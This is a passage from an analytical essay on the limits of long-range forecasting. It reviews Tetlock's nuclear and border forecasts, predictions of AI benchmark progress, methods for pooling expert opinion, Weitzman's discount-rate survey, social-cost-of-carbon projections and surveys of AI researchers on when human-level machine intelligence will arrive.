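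Most forecasters also did not say how confident they were, so Muehlhauser could not check their calibration. He usually could not tell whether the questions had been hard either, because nobody had asked ordinary educated people the same questions or extended the existing trend for comparison. Apparently nobody involved in even the best-known exercises checked how the forecasts turned out, so the forecasters may have had little reason to try to be accurate.

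Muehlhauser thought Tetlock's studies of political forecasts came closest to avoiding these problems. Tetlock had written that there was no evidence that anyone could predict politics or economics ten years ahead, apart from "the excruciatingly obvious" and lucky hits. His 25-year forecasts were not yet due at that time.

### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

In 1988 Tetlock asked 13 people how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 people similar questions, and 40 more about whether borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. In 2022 Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

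Anyone who had worked or published on the subject counted as a specialist. There were 4 specialists on nuclear weapons in 1988 and 11 in 1997, and 9 on borders. The rest were highly educated generalists. The table gives the Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Subject and horizon | Repeating the base rate | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
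| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The forecasters usually beat the base rates, which is fairly impressive because those rates were calculated from the outcomes themselves, which nobody could have known in advance. Both groups were well calibrated on nuclear weapons, but the specialists did better because their resolution was twice as high. At 25 years, they gave an average of 72% to the nuclear declarations that happened and 9% to those that did not, while the generalists gave 52% and 13%. On borders, the specialists gave 37% to the changes that happened, slightly less than the generalists' 41%, and both groups gave 14% to those that did not.

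The only new nuclear powers were India and Pakistan, which tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea, which did so in 2006. In 1997, one forecaster wrote that India and Pakistan were on the verge of declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. These forecasts were remarkable, but there are very few of them. India and Pakistan tested within weeks of each other, so their tests are hardly independent cases. The published comparison of specialists with generalists uses 126 combinations of country and horizon, but these overlap, because a country that tests a weapon within five years has also tested one within ten and 25. The significance test therefore overstates the evidence for the specialists' advantage.

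Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. The 25-year questions were a sideline in a larger project, and the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country. They had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. The researchers also chose things that change slowly, to give forecasters "a sporting chance", and the period turned out to be fairly calm.

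In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues replied to commentaries by three specialists in world politics. One of them, Treisman, had suggested that expertise helps most when causes are regular enough for specialists to learn but not so regular that everyone knows them. Countries that build a nuclear bomb must meet much the same technical requirements, whereas borders change for many local reasons. He also pointed out that long-range forecasts are sometimes easier than short-range ones, as with the effect of economic development on democracy.

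Tetlock and colleagues calculated how often forecasters gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that did not. Guessing would score 50%. On nuclear weapons, specialists scored 98% at five years and 97% at 25, while generalists fell from 93% to 89%. On borders, scores fell from 86% to 75%. If these figures are typical, the subject matters at least as much as the horizon, since 25-year forecasts of nuclear weapons were better than five-year forecasts of borders.

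Solingen proposed that the generalists expected threatened countries to want nuclear weapons and paid too little attention to domestic politics and sanctions. The forecasts fit this reasonably well. Eight countries would seem risky on such a view but did not declare nuclear weapons, and the generalists gave higher probabilities than the specialists for all of them except Germany and Iran. Poast objected that policymakers benefit more from knowing what would raise or lower a risk than from knowing its probability. Tetlock and colleagues largely accepted this, and the point applies even more to a forecast for 2150, which nobody alive today is likely to see resolved.

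The specialists had given Iran a 52% chance of declaring itself a nuclear power within 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues found that if it had done so, the specialists' advantage would have been slightly larger. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had also done so, the advantage would have shrunk from 0.03 to 0.02, and everyone's scores would have been much worse. We can score forecasts against only one course of history, which may have been lucky or unlucky for the forecasters.

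### Nuclear war by 2097

In 1997 Tetlock also asked how likely it was that anyone would use a nuclear weapon against a military or civilian target. These are the average answers:

| Horizon | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years, to 2007 | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years, to 2022 | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years, to 2047 | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years, to 2097 | 40% | 42% |

Nobody used a nuclear weapon in war between 1997 and 2022, so the specialists scored better at both 10 and 25 years. But all the forecasters were predicting the same event, and when an event does not happen, whoever gave it the lower probability scores better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if there had been a nuclear war before 2007, the generalists would have had the better average Brier score, 0.73 against 0.85. A nuclear attack tomorrow would settle the forecasts for 2047 and 2097, but without one we can't score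 them until those dates.

The specialists' forecasts up to 2022 were more accurate than the generalists', but Tetlock and colleagues concluded that knowing this does not reduce the uncertainty about 2047 or 2097. If we treat each group's averages as one person's forecast, the specialists gave an 89% chance of reaching 2022 without a first use of nuclear weapons, and a 29% chance of a first use between 2022 and 2097. The implied probability of a first use in those 75 years, given none before then, is 29/89, or about 33%. For the generalists it is 24/82, or about 29%. So the specialists, who were less worried than the generalists about the first 25 years, were slightly more worried about the next 75.

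### Military technology over 20 to 30 years

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 predictions about land warfare in 2020 from works published between 1991 and 2000, including a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists judged how far each prediction had come true, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.76. Predictions about sensors, electronic warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

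We can't judge calibration from these figures, because Kott and Perconti removed phrases such as "if sufficient progress is made" and treated every prediction as a plain statement. Their list includes one prediction that an electromagnetic gun would operate on an aircraft and another that such guns would not be available on ground or air platforms, so at least one had to be wrong. They also did not count technologies that appeared without anyone predicting them. They consider a failure to predict a technology as serious as a false prediction, and for a singularity it may be more serious.

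An earlier study by Fye and colleagues, which Kott and Perconti summarise, found that only 14% of technology forecasts beyond 11 years succeeded. The two studies used very different tests. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as correct if its timing was off by no more than 30% of the predicted wait. If someone in 2000 had predicted a robot scout by 2020, Fye and colleagues would have required it to appear between 2014 and 2026, but Kott and Perconti would also have accepted one from 2005. So forecasters may often predict the right inventions but get the dates wrong.

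Forecasts about information technology also did better in Albright's study of predictions made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of those on computers and communications were right, compared with less than half in other fields. Albright attributed this to computers already becoming steadily cheaper and more powerful in 1967. This is mildly encouraging for people who forecast machine intelligence from trends in computing, but most of the successful predictions described devices that engineers could already imagine, and the trends behind them continued.

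### Forecasting what has already happened

Researchers can evaluate long-range forecasting methods sooner by testing them on past data. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* compares six statistical models using long records of ten economic variables from several countries. Some simple models were reasonably well calibrated at 10 and 25 years. One of them is a random walk, which assumes that a variable does not tend to return to any fixed level. Its range of forecasts therefore widens with the horizon, and can be too wide to guide a decision even when it is correct.

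Human forecasters are harder to test this way because they know what happened. The economist David Rhys Bernard avoided this problem by using randomised trials, whose results are much less well known than the outcomes of wars. He and his co-authors asked 511 people to predict the effects found in seven trials that had followed their participants for at least five years, and collected almost 26,000 forecasts. Experienced forecasters and academics did better than lay people. Bernard reports on Manifund, in *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, that the experienced forecasters also beat the academics on both short-run and long-run effects. This suggests that some forecasting skill carries over to longer horizons, though five years is much shorter than a century, and a trial measures one intervention at a time.

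### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts about AI come due sooner. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 169 people. Some were subject experts and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

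| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would occur. But rapid progress in language models drove all four. If they always occurred together, the chance could have been as high as 2.3%. The result is closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones, but even one surprise at 2.3% reflects poorly on the forecasts.

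The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. In 2024, machines removed about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million for superforecasters and 0.60 million for experts. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were more accurate than members of the public, but no more accurate than a simple rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend.

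Later forecasts had shorter horizons and came closer. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. On simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60% and AI reached 72.6%. They underestimated AI on a test of hacking skills by 20 percentage points. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue growth and overestimated public attention to AI.

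AI nearly reached some of the newest forecasts before the survey that collected them had closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. Participants forecast the length of software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. AI could complete tasks of 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, the evaluation organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The increase from 1.5 hours was already more than four fifths of what the experts expected by the end of the year.

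These errors are good evidence that forecasters have tended to expect AI to progress too slowly, but much weaker evidence about a singularity by 2150, because the scores don't show why the forecasters were wrong. Someone who expected AI to win an Olympiad medal five years later than it did would hardly need to change a forecast for 2150 if only the date was wrong, but would need to change it a great deal if the mistake came from believing in an obstacle that did not exist.

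Short-range accuracy does not help readers choose among long-range forecasts either. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100, which nobody can score yet. The correlations were all close to zero, so the most accurate participants' estimates did not differ consistently from everyone else's.

### How many results a test needs

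Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of many unrelated events, and a critic thinks the true rate is 20%. The usual approximation for the number of results needed to tell who is right is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.1 × 0.9) + 0.842 × √(0.2 × 0.8)) / (0.2 − 0.1)]² ≈ 69

Using 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly favoring the critic to 5%, and using 0.842 gives an 80% chance of favoring the critic if the critic is right. Out of 69 events, we would expect about 7 to happen if the forecaster is right and 14 if the critic is right.

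No forecasting programme has 69 resolved probabilities for events a century ahead. Distinguishing smaller probabilities takes even more results, about 790 to tell 1% from 2%. About nine events of equal difficulty could settle a disagreement as wide as 3% versus 30%, but a singularity would provide only one.

The events must also be independent, which is hard to arrange. At least eight of Tetlock's border questions were about Russia and its neighbours, so one change of policy in Moscow could have affected several of them. If every pair of events has a correlation of ρ, then n events are worth only

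n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 69 events are worth about nine, and no number of events is ever worth more than ten. A programme that asked 10,000 questions this year and scored them in 2126 would still have observed only one century. To learn how well people forecast centuries in general, researchers would need to repeat it over many centuries, while hoping that forecasters' methods did not change.

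### From 25 years to 100

Tetlock and colleagues fitted curves to the forecasters' Brier scores and extended them to longer horizons. On nuclear weapons, both groups would still do better after 100 years than someone who answered 50% to everything. On borders, they would lose that advantage soon after 50 years. These projections depend heavily on the choice of curve, because there are scores for only three horizons. The curve they used eventually rises towards 1, the score of someone who is always certain and always wrong, even though forecasters who recognise that they know nothing can score 0.25 by answering 50% every time.

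A simpler calculation shows how uncertain the specialists' accuracy at 100 years is. At 25 years, the nuclear specialists' error was about half that of repeating the base rate. If this advantage halves every 25 years from then on, they will do only about 6% better than the base rate at 100 years. If it takes a century to halve, they will do about 30% better. The data don't rule out either figure. The border specialists' advantage was already small at 25 years, at about 12%.

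Tetlock and colleagues imagine an optimist who argues that anyone who gives a good 25-year record no weight must be certain that some break will make the past irrelevant. This is a fair argument for giving the record some weight, but that weight may be small, and there are specific reasons to expect the specialists' advantage to fade. In 1997 they could look at which countries already had nuclear weapons programmes, including Pakistan and North Korea, which both went on to test weapons. Countries that test their first weapon in the 2090s may not start their programmes until long after those forecasters have died, and some of those countries may not exist yet.

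Bernard and the economist Eva Vivalt wrote the chapter "What Are the Prospects of Forecasting the Far Future?" in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad. According to a reader's essay, *Bridging Data and Humanity*, they see serious difficulties in forecasting decades or centuries ahead, including incomplete data and effects out of proportion to their causes. Both difficulties are worse for a singularity than for nuclear weapons. In 1997 specialists could study how several countries had acquired nuclear weapons and how others had given up trying, but nobody has yet seen a singularity begin or fail.

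It seems reasonable to trust a good nuclear specialist slightly more than a generalist about which countries will have nuclear weapons in 2126. We don't know which of the two to trust more about a singularity. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts predicted the next three years of AI progress better than superforecasters did, but those questions were about test scores and a mathematics medal, and the next large group of questions won't be resolved until 2030.

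## How expert opinions are combined, and what combining cannot add

If we don't know which expert to trust about a singularity, we can ask several and combine their answers. An opinion pool is a rule for turning several people's probabilities into one. Different rules can give very different results, and none of them can add evidence that the experts lack.

### Four experts and three rules

Suppose four experts put the probability of a singularity by 2150 at 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The average is 15.3%. The median, halfway between the two middle answers, is 5.5%. A third method uses odds, the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not. The experts' odds are 1/999, 1/99, 1/9 and 1. Multiplying them and taking the fourth root gives their geometric mean, which corresponds to a probability of 3.2%. The highest of the three results is nearly five times the lowest.

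The rules differ mainly in how they treat extreme answers.

| Experts' answers | Average | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 50% | 15.3% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.001%, 1%, 10%, 50% | 15.3% | 5.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 90% | 25.3% | 5.5% | 5.3% |

If the most sceptical expert divides their probability by 100, the average barely changes, but the geometric mean falls by two thirds. If that expert says exactly zero, the geometric mean is zero whatever the others say.

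The average makes sense if we think one expert has the right model of the world and we have no idea which. It also keeps forecasts for different periods consistent. Suppose Ines gives a singularity a 40% chance before 2100 and a 10% chance between 2100 and 2150, while Jan says 10% and 40%. Both give a 50% chance of a singularity by 2150, and so does their average. But if we take geometric means for the three possibilities (before 2100, between 2100 and 2150, and not by 2150) and rescale them to sum to 100%, the chance by 2150 is 44%.

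The geometric mean of odds handles new evidence better than the average of probabilities does. If all four experts agree that a discovery doubles the odds, their pooled odds double too. Averaging gives 21.8% if we pool after the discovery, but 26.5% if we pool before it and then double the odds. The geometric mean of odds has also been more accurate than the average or the median on questions about world politics with known answers.

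All three rules also ignore how far the experts' evidence overlaps. Suppose two scientists both start at 10%, and each then finds evidence that makes the event four times as likely relative to its not happening. Each now says 31%, and any of the three rules gives 31%. That is correct if they found the same evidence, but if their evidence was independent, the odds should rise sixteenfold, which gives 64%. Some researchers allow for this by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1, which moves the probability away from 50%. A power of 1.5 would turn the four experts' 3.2% into 0.6%. Researchers usually choose the power that worked best on past questions, but there are no such questions for 2150.

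### Independent and shared errors

Averaging works well when people make different mistakes. Suppose a thousand economists estimate average annual income growth over the next century, and each is typically wrong by one percentage point. If their errors are independent, the overestimates and underestimates mostly cancel, and the average is typically wrong by only 0.03 points. The resulting estimate of income a century from now would typically be off by about 3%.

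Economists have read the same papers and studied the same countries, so part of each error is likely to be common to all of them. If σ is the typical size of one person's error and ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors, the typical error of the average is

σ × √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n]

So n experts provide as much information as n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent experts. The same formula applies to correlated events in a forecasting test.

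| Number of experts | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

With a correlation of 0.3, a thousand economists provide about as much information as 3.3 independent ones, hardly more than a hundred economists would. Their average is typically wrong by 0.55 points, which makes income in a century uncertain by a factor of about 1.7. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found more generally that the value of each extra source can fall very rapidly when sources depend on one another.

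Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the experts share. If all the economists ignore a possibility that would lower growth by one point, their average is one point too high whether there are ten of them or ten thousand. A researcher who has the answers to many questions can estimate how much error the experts share by checking how often they err in the same direction, but no one can do this for a single event in 2150.

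An analyst can't detect the problem from the spread of the answers either. In the example with a correlation of 0.3, an analyst who treated the thousand answers as independent would calculate from their spread that the average was accurate to within about 0.026 points. The true error would typically be about twenty times larger, because the error that everyone shares shifts all the answers together and so doesn't change their spread.

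Forecasters are especially likely to share errors about a singularity, because nobody has seen one and most of them rely on the same few trends and arguments. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI reached it that year. Adding a thousand more people who thought the same way would have measured that group's opinion more precisely, but it would not have corrected their shared error.

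### What a panel can add

Pooling is still useful. Some differences between experts come from haste, rounding or misread questions, and averaging removes much of that noise. A panel can also combine evidence held by different members. In 1997, one specialist might have known about Pakistan's nuclear programme and another about North Korea's, and a panel with both could have made better forecasts than either alone.

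A panel also shows where people disagree, if it publishes the individual answers. A reader who sees only the combined figure of 3.2% cannot tell that one expert said 0.1% and another 50%. If the two explain their reasons, they may discover that they are just using different definitions of a singularity.

Discussion of this kind is part of the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024) reviewed 67 estimates covering 13 kinds of threat to humanity in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*. They found no single best method but wanted researchers to use Delphi and similar structured methods more often, and complained that people still cite poorly made estimates when better ones exist. I think they are right to favour structured methods, but agreement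 among experts who have seen one another's answers is weaker evidence than the same agreement among experts who have not.

### Weighting experts by test questions

Roger Cooke's 1991 method gives more weight to experts who are good at judging their own uncertainty. Each expert answers test questions whose answers the researchers know but the expert does not. For each question, the expert gives a median and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time.

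Suppose Mia and Leo each answer 11 test questions. Mia's ranges miss the true answer once, and her medians are too high about as often as too low. Leo's ranges miss six times, three times on each side. The researchers calculate the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck, which is about 71% for Mia and 0.3% for Leo on the usual approximation. They multiply this probability by a score that rewards narrow ranges, because otherwise an expert could do well with ranges too wide to be useful. Leo will get very little weight unless his ranges are enormously narrower than Mia's.

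Eleven questions are enough to expose Leo but not a slightly overconfident expert. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 80% of the time still has about a one in three chance of missing at most one of the 11.

The method also needs test questions that call for the same skill as the real ones. Studies have generally found that performance weighting gives narrower and more accurate ranges, even on test questions that weren't used to set the weights, but researchers already know the answers to all those questions. An economist who judges uncertainty well about last year's statistics may or may not be as good at it for 2150, and nobody will find out in time to change the weights. Weighting also cannot add a possibility that every expert has left out.

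### Rewarding forecasts of other forecasts

Reciprocal scoring, which Tetlock and others have proposed, addresses a different problem, which is that people forecasting 2150 have little reason to make an effort because they will never collect a reward for being right. The organisers divide skilled forecasters into two groups that cannot communicate, ask each forecaster to predict the other group's median forecast, and pay them soon afterwards according to how close they come. A forecaster who thinks the other group is skilled and trying to find the truth may then give a prediction close to their own best guess about the truth.

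This method needs forecasters who have proven skill and who believe that the other group is also aiming at the truth. It also discourages people from using what only they know. Suppose a forecaster finds an obstacle that lowers her own probability of a singularity to 2%, but she expects the other group, which hasn't heard of it, to say 20%. She will earn more by answering 20%. And if both groups have read the same mistaken article, they can predict each other's answers perfectly and all be wrong.

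On questions that resolve soon, organisers can check whether the groups' predictions of each other were also close to the truth, and drop the method if they were not. On questions about a century from now, they can measure only agreement while any of the participants are alive. The reward may usefully encourage people to think harder, but they cannot learn from it whether their reasoning is sound.

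### Weitzman's survey of discount rates

Weitzman's *Gamma Discounting* (2001) may contain the largest pool of opinions in economics about the distant future. He asked about 2,800 economists for the single real interest rate at which governments should discount the costs and benefits of projects to limit climate change. He received 2,160 answers from 49 countries, ranging from −3% to 27%. He encouraged quick answers with phrases such as "gut feeling" and "off the top of your head".

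The average was about 4%, but Weitzman did not recommend using 4% at every horizon. For each economist's rate, he worked out what a future dollar would be worth today, and then averaged those values. If r₁ to rₙ are the economists' rates, the pooled rate R for a horizon of H years satisfies

exp(−H × R) = (1/n) × Σ exp(−H × rᵢ)

Suppose one economist gives a discount rate of 1% and another gives 7%. Averaging the present values these rates imply produces a pooled rate of 4% for next year, 1.7% for a century and 1.2% for 400 years. At 7%, a dollar a century away is worth almost nothing today, so nearly all of the average value comes from the economist who said 1%.

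After discarding the 49 answers of zero or less, Weitzman fitted a smooth curve called a gamma distribution to the rest. The pooled rate falls from 4% for next year to 2.4% for a century and 1.3% for 400 years. At the pooled rate, a loss of $1 million in 400 years is worth about $6,000 today, compared with about 11 cents at a constant 4%.

Dasgupta received the questionnaire but did not send in a number. Weitzman was interested in horizons of 300 years or more. In the usual formula, the discount rate depends on consumption growth, so a constant rate generally requires constant growth over that time. Dasgupta thought the question "restricted economic possibilities in an unacceptable way". For example, if growth slowly fell from 2% to zero, η were 2, and well-being were not discounted for time alone, the right rate would fall from 4% to zero, which nobody could express with one number.

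Weitzman asked for one number because he thought policymakers find changing rates hard to grasp. Dasgupta wondered drily what policymakers would say if they heard this. Dasgupta also showed that the declining rate depends on an assumption about the uncertainty. The rate declines if growth is constant but its level is unknown. In Dasgupta's own model, where returns vary independently from year to year, the rate for safe benefits stays constant as long as the uncertainty is modest. Once the uncertainty is large enough for Proposition 4 to apply, the model gives no discount rate.

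About 640 of the economists Weitzman invited did not give a number. Most of them may have been busy, but if others shared Dasgupta's objection, the pool excludes them. Weitzman assumed in his question that a constant rate makes sense, but with any objectors left out, the 2,160 answers look like evidence that it does.

### Ethics or forecasts

Freeman and Groom (2014), in *Positively gamma discounting*, showed that the pooled result also depends on what the economists thought Weitzman was asking. Weitzman did not ask how they had interpreted his question, so some may have said how much weight we ought to give to future people, while others may have predicted the interest rates that markets will offer.

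If the answers are ethical judgements, more of them give a better picture of the disagreement but do nothing to reduce it. Weitzman's formula is then defensible, though Freeman and Groom point out that majority voting would lead to the median instead. If the answers are forecasts of the same future interest rate, the differences between them are errors, and errors can cancel. With n independent and unbiased forecasters whose errors have a standard deviation of σ, and r̄ as the average of their answers, the pooled rate is

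R = r̄ − σ²H/(2n)

With 2,160 forecasters, the last term is less than 0.01 percentage points even at 400 years, so the rate hardly declines at all.

Freeman and Groom knew that economists' errors are not independent. They could not measure the correlation, so they tried several assumptions about it. The most cautious assumption treats the 2,160 economists as equivalent to only 12 independent ones. They applied the resulting rates to estimates of future costs and benefits.

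| Present value | Answers as ethics | Answers as forecasts (worth 12 economists) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from a ton of carbon | $15.93 | $5.35 |
| Closing nuclear power stations, 50 years later than planned | £13.4 billion | £4.9 billion |
| Benefits of the High Speed 2 railway | £21.0 billion | £12.9 billion |

The survey answers are the same in both columns, and yet the harm from carbon differs threefold.

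Even 12 may be too high. The model of correlation behind it is more complicated than the formula used earlier in this section. Under the simpler formula, a correlation of only 0.08 between every pair makes 2,160 economists equivalent to 12 independent ones, and a correlation of 0.3 makes them equivalent to 3.3. Replacing n with 3.3 gives a rate of about 3.1% for a century, between Weitzman's 2.4% and the flat 4%.

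Later researchers asked more careful questions. Drupp, Freeman and Groom (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, surveyed economists about the separate parts of the discount rate. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, in *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, compared answers from 197 economists and 29 philosophers for a horizon of at least 100 years. On average, the economists thought ethics should get 61.5% of the weight in choosing the rate, and the philosophers 78.5%. Weitzman's respondents probably mixed ethics and forecasts too, but nobody recorded the proportions.

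Of the economists, 77% found a rate of 2% acceptable, as did all but one of the philosophers who answered that question. But only 52% of the philosophers gave any numbers, compared with 94% of the economists, and the two groups often had different reasons for similar rates. Their agreement is useful to a government that needs a rate many people can accept, but it is much weaker evidence about what the economy will do, which was only part of the question.

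### Projections of income to 2300

Resources for the Future, a research organisation in Washington, pooled expert opinions in a more elaborate way to improve estimates of the social cost of carbon, which is the harm in dollars done by emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Some of that harm will occur two or three centuries from now, and its size will depend partly on how rich people are then. The US government had been using five scenarios, which it treated as equally likely and extended by assuming that economic growth would fall steadily to zero in 2300.

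Rennert, Prest and colleagues (2021), in *The Social Cost of Carbon*, replaced the scenarios with probabilities. For income, they began with 2,000 simulated futures from Müller, Stock and Watson's statistical model, which uses data on 113 countries since 1900. They then interviewed ten specialists in economic growth for about two hours each. Following Cooke's method, the specialists first answered 11 test questions. For each of the years 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300, they then gave five levels of income per person in the rich countries of the OECD, ranging from one they thought had a 1% chance of being too high to one with a 99% chance.

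Rennert and colleagues averaged the experts' distributions, once with equal weights and once with weights based on the test questions. The two medians differed for the earlier dates but were nearly the same by 2300. The researchers then adjusted the probabilities of the 2,000 simulated futures to fit the experts' views. The weight given to those views rises from zero in 2030 to 100% in 2200, so the projections rely most on the experts at the dates where there is least evidence that anyone can forecast.

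The combined distribution for long-run growth runs from −0.6% a year at the 1st percentile to 4.4% at the 99th. From 2020 to 2300, the lower rate would reduce income per person to less than a fifth of its starting level, and the higher rate would multiply it by about 170,000. The combined distribution is still narrower than the one from the statistical model alone, and its median is lower. The experts may have known something that the historical data do not show, or they may have shared a mistaken sense of what is plausible.

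Expert advice widened the range of one long-term population forecast. Nine demographers reviewed an extension of the United Nations' method and thought it gave too little probability to very low birth rates. The revised median for 2300 is 7.5 billion people, with a 90% range from 2.8 to 20.5 billion. Identifying a specific reason that a model is overconfident, as this panel did, is a good use of experts even when nobody can test the final probabilities.

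Some of the judgements about income are harder to defend. Rennert and colleagues asked the growth experts to leave out the effects of further climate change, because another part of the calculation would subtract them. Several experts said they could not separate those effects from other things that might slow growth, so the final estimate may count some of the harm twice.

Rennert and colleagues also excluded the answers of one expert, who had allowed for events that would end civilisation. They explained that such events were outside the survey's scope and incompatible with the assumptions of federal policy analysis, and that the answers distorted the combined distribution. Excluding them is reasonable for forecasting income on the condition that civilisation survives. But the excluded answers could have mattered a great deal. In an equally weighted panel of ten, one person who gives collapse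 more than a 10% chance is enough to place it within the worst 1% of the pooled distribution, and low-growth futures contribute heavily to the social cost of carbon.

At the other extreme, they removed some of the statistical model's fastest-growing futures because no country had sustained such growth for so long. Someone who believes Roodman's equation, which gives a median date of 2047 for an explosion in output, would say those were the futures that mattered most. Adding Roodman to the panel would have changed the numbers but not shown whether his equation or the long record of steady growth is the better guide.

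### From $190 to no figure

Federal agencies had used estimates of this kind since 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). When Rennert and colleagues published their projections, the government's provisional figure was $51 per ton. In 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency combined the projections with new estimates of climate damage and a lower discount rate, and arrived at about $190 per ton.

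In January 2025, President Trump disbanded the group responsible for the government's estimates and withdrew its guidance. In May, the White House revoked the $190 figure (Chemnick 2025, *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*). In the memo to agencies, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (2025), Clark tells them to do no more analysis of greenhouse gases than the law requires, and not to put a dollar value on the harm even where they must count the emissions. Clark argues that the uncertainties are too great, including those about future economic growth, world population, new technology and the choice of discount rate. The projections and the surveys of economists had been attempts to quantify these four.

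The Environmental Protection Agency went further in February 2026, repealing its formal finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, along with the vehicle emission standards based on it, according to Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*. The organisation's researchers still include the social cost of greenhouse gases in their analysis of the repeal, according to an article of the same name in its magazine, *Resources*.

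Clark is right that the figures for growth and population are highly uncertain, and pooling the views of ten economists did not change that. But when an agency adds up the costs and benefits of a rule in dollars, leaving out the harm from emissions has the same effect on the total as valuing it at zero. Uncertainty about income in 2300 is a reason to give a wide range for that harm, but does not make zero a better estimate than $51 or $190.

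## What expert surveys about a singularity contain

The economists in Weitzman's survey may have understood one question in two ways. AI researchers have given answers decades apart to two questions that mean almost the same thing. Nobody can score their forecasts of human-level machines yet, but the answers show how much the forecasts depend on the wording and on who replies.

### 170 answers from 2012 and 2013

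*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Müller and Bostrom invited about 550 people, and 170 replied. Some had attended conferences on the theory of AI or on AGI, some belonged to a Greek association of AI researchers, and some were among the 100 most cited authors in the field. Each gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such machines existing, assuming no serious disruption to science.

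The median year for a 50% chance was 2040, but the mean was 2081. Respondents could give any year up to 5000, and a few very late answers raise the mean without moving the median. Both figures leave out seven people who thought the chance would never reach 50%.

The results also depend on who replied. The response rate was 65% among people from the AGI conferences, who think researchers should aim for general AI now, and 10% among the Greek researchers. The AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 answers. Its median was 2040, while the medians of the other three groups were between 2048 and 2050.

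Müller and Bostrom also asked about an outcome closer to a singularity. They asked how likely it was that, within 30 years of the first such machines, others would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answer was 75% overall, 90% in the AGI group and 50% among the most cited authors.

Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. About 18% of respondents ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim" when asked how researchers might build such machines, but only two people said that the chance of such machines existing would never reach 10%.

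Müller and Bostrom also reprint a poll, taken at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, on when machines would first be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. 41% of respondents said more than 50 years away, and another 41% said never. The poll had different respondents and stricter wording than the 2012 survey, so we can't tell whether opinion changed between the two.

### Always about 20 years away

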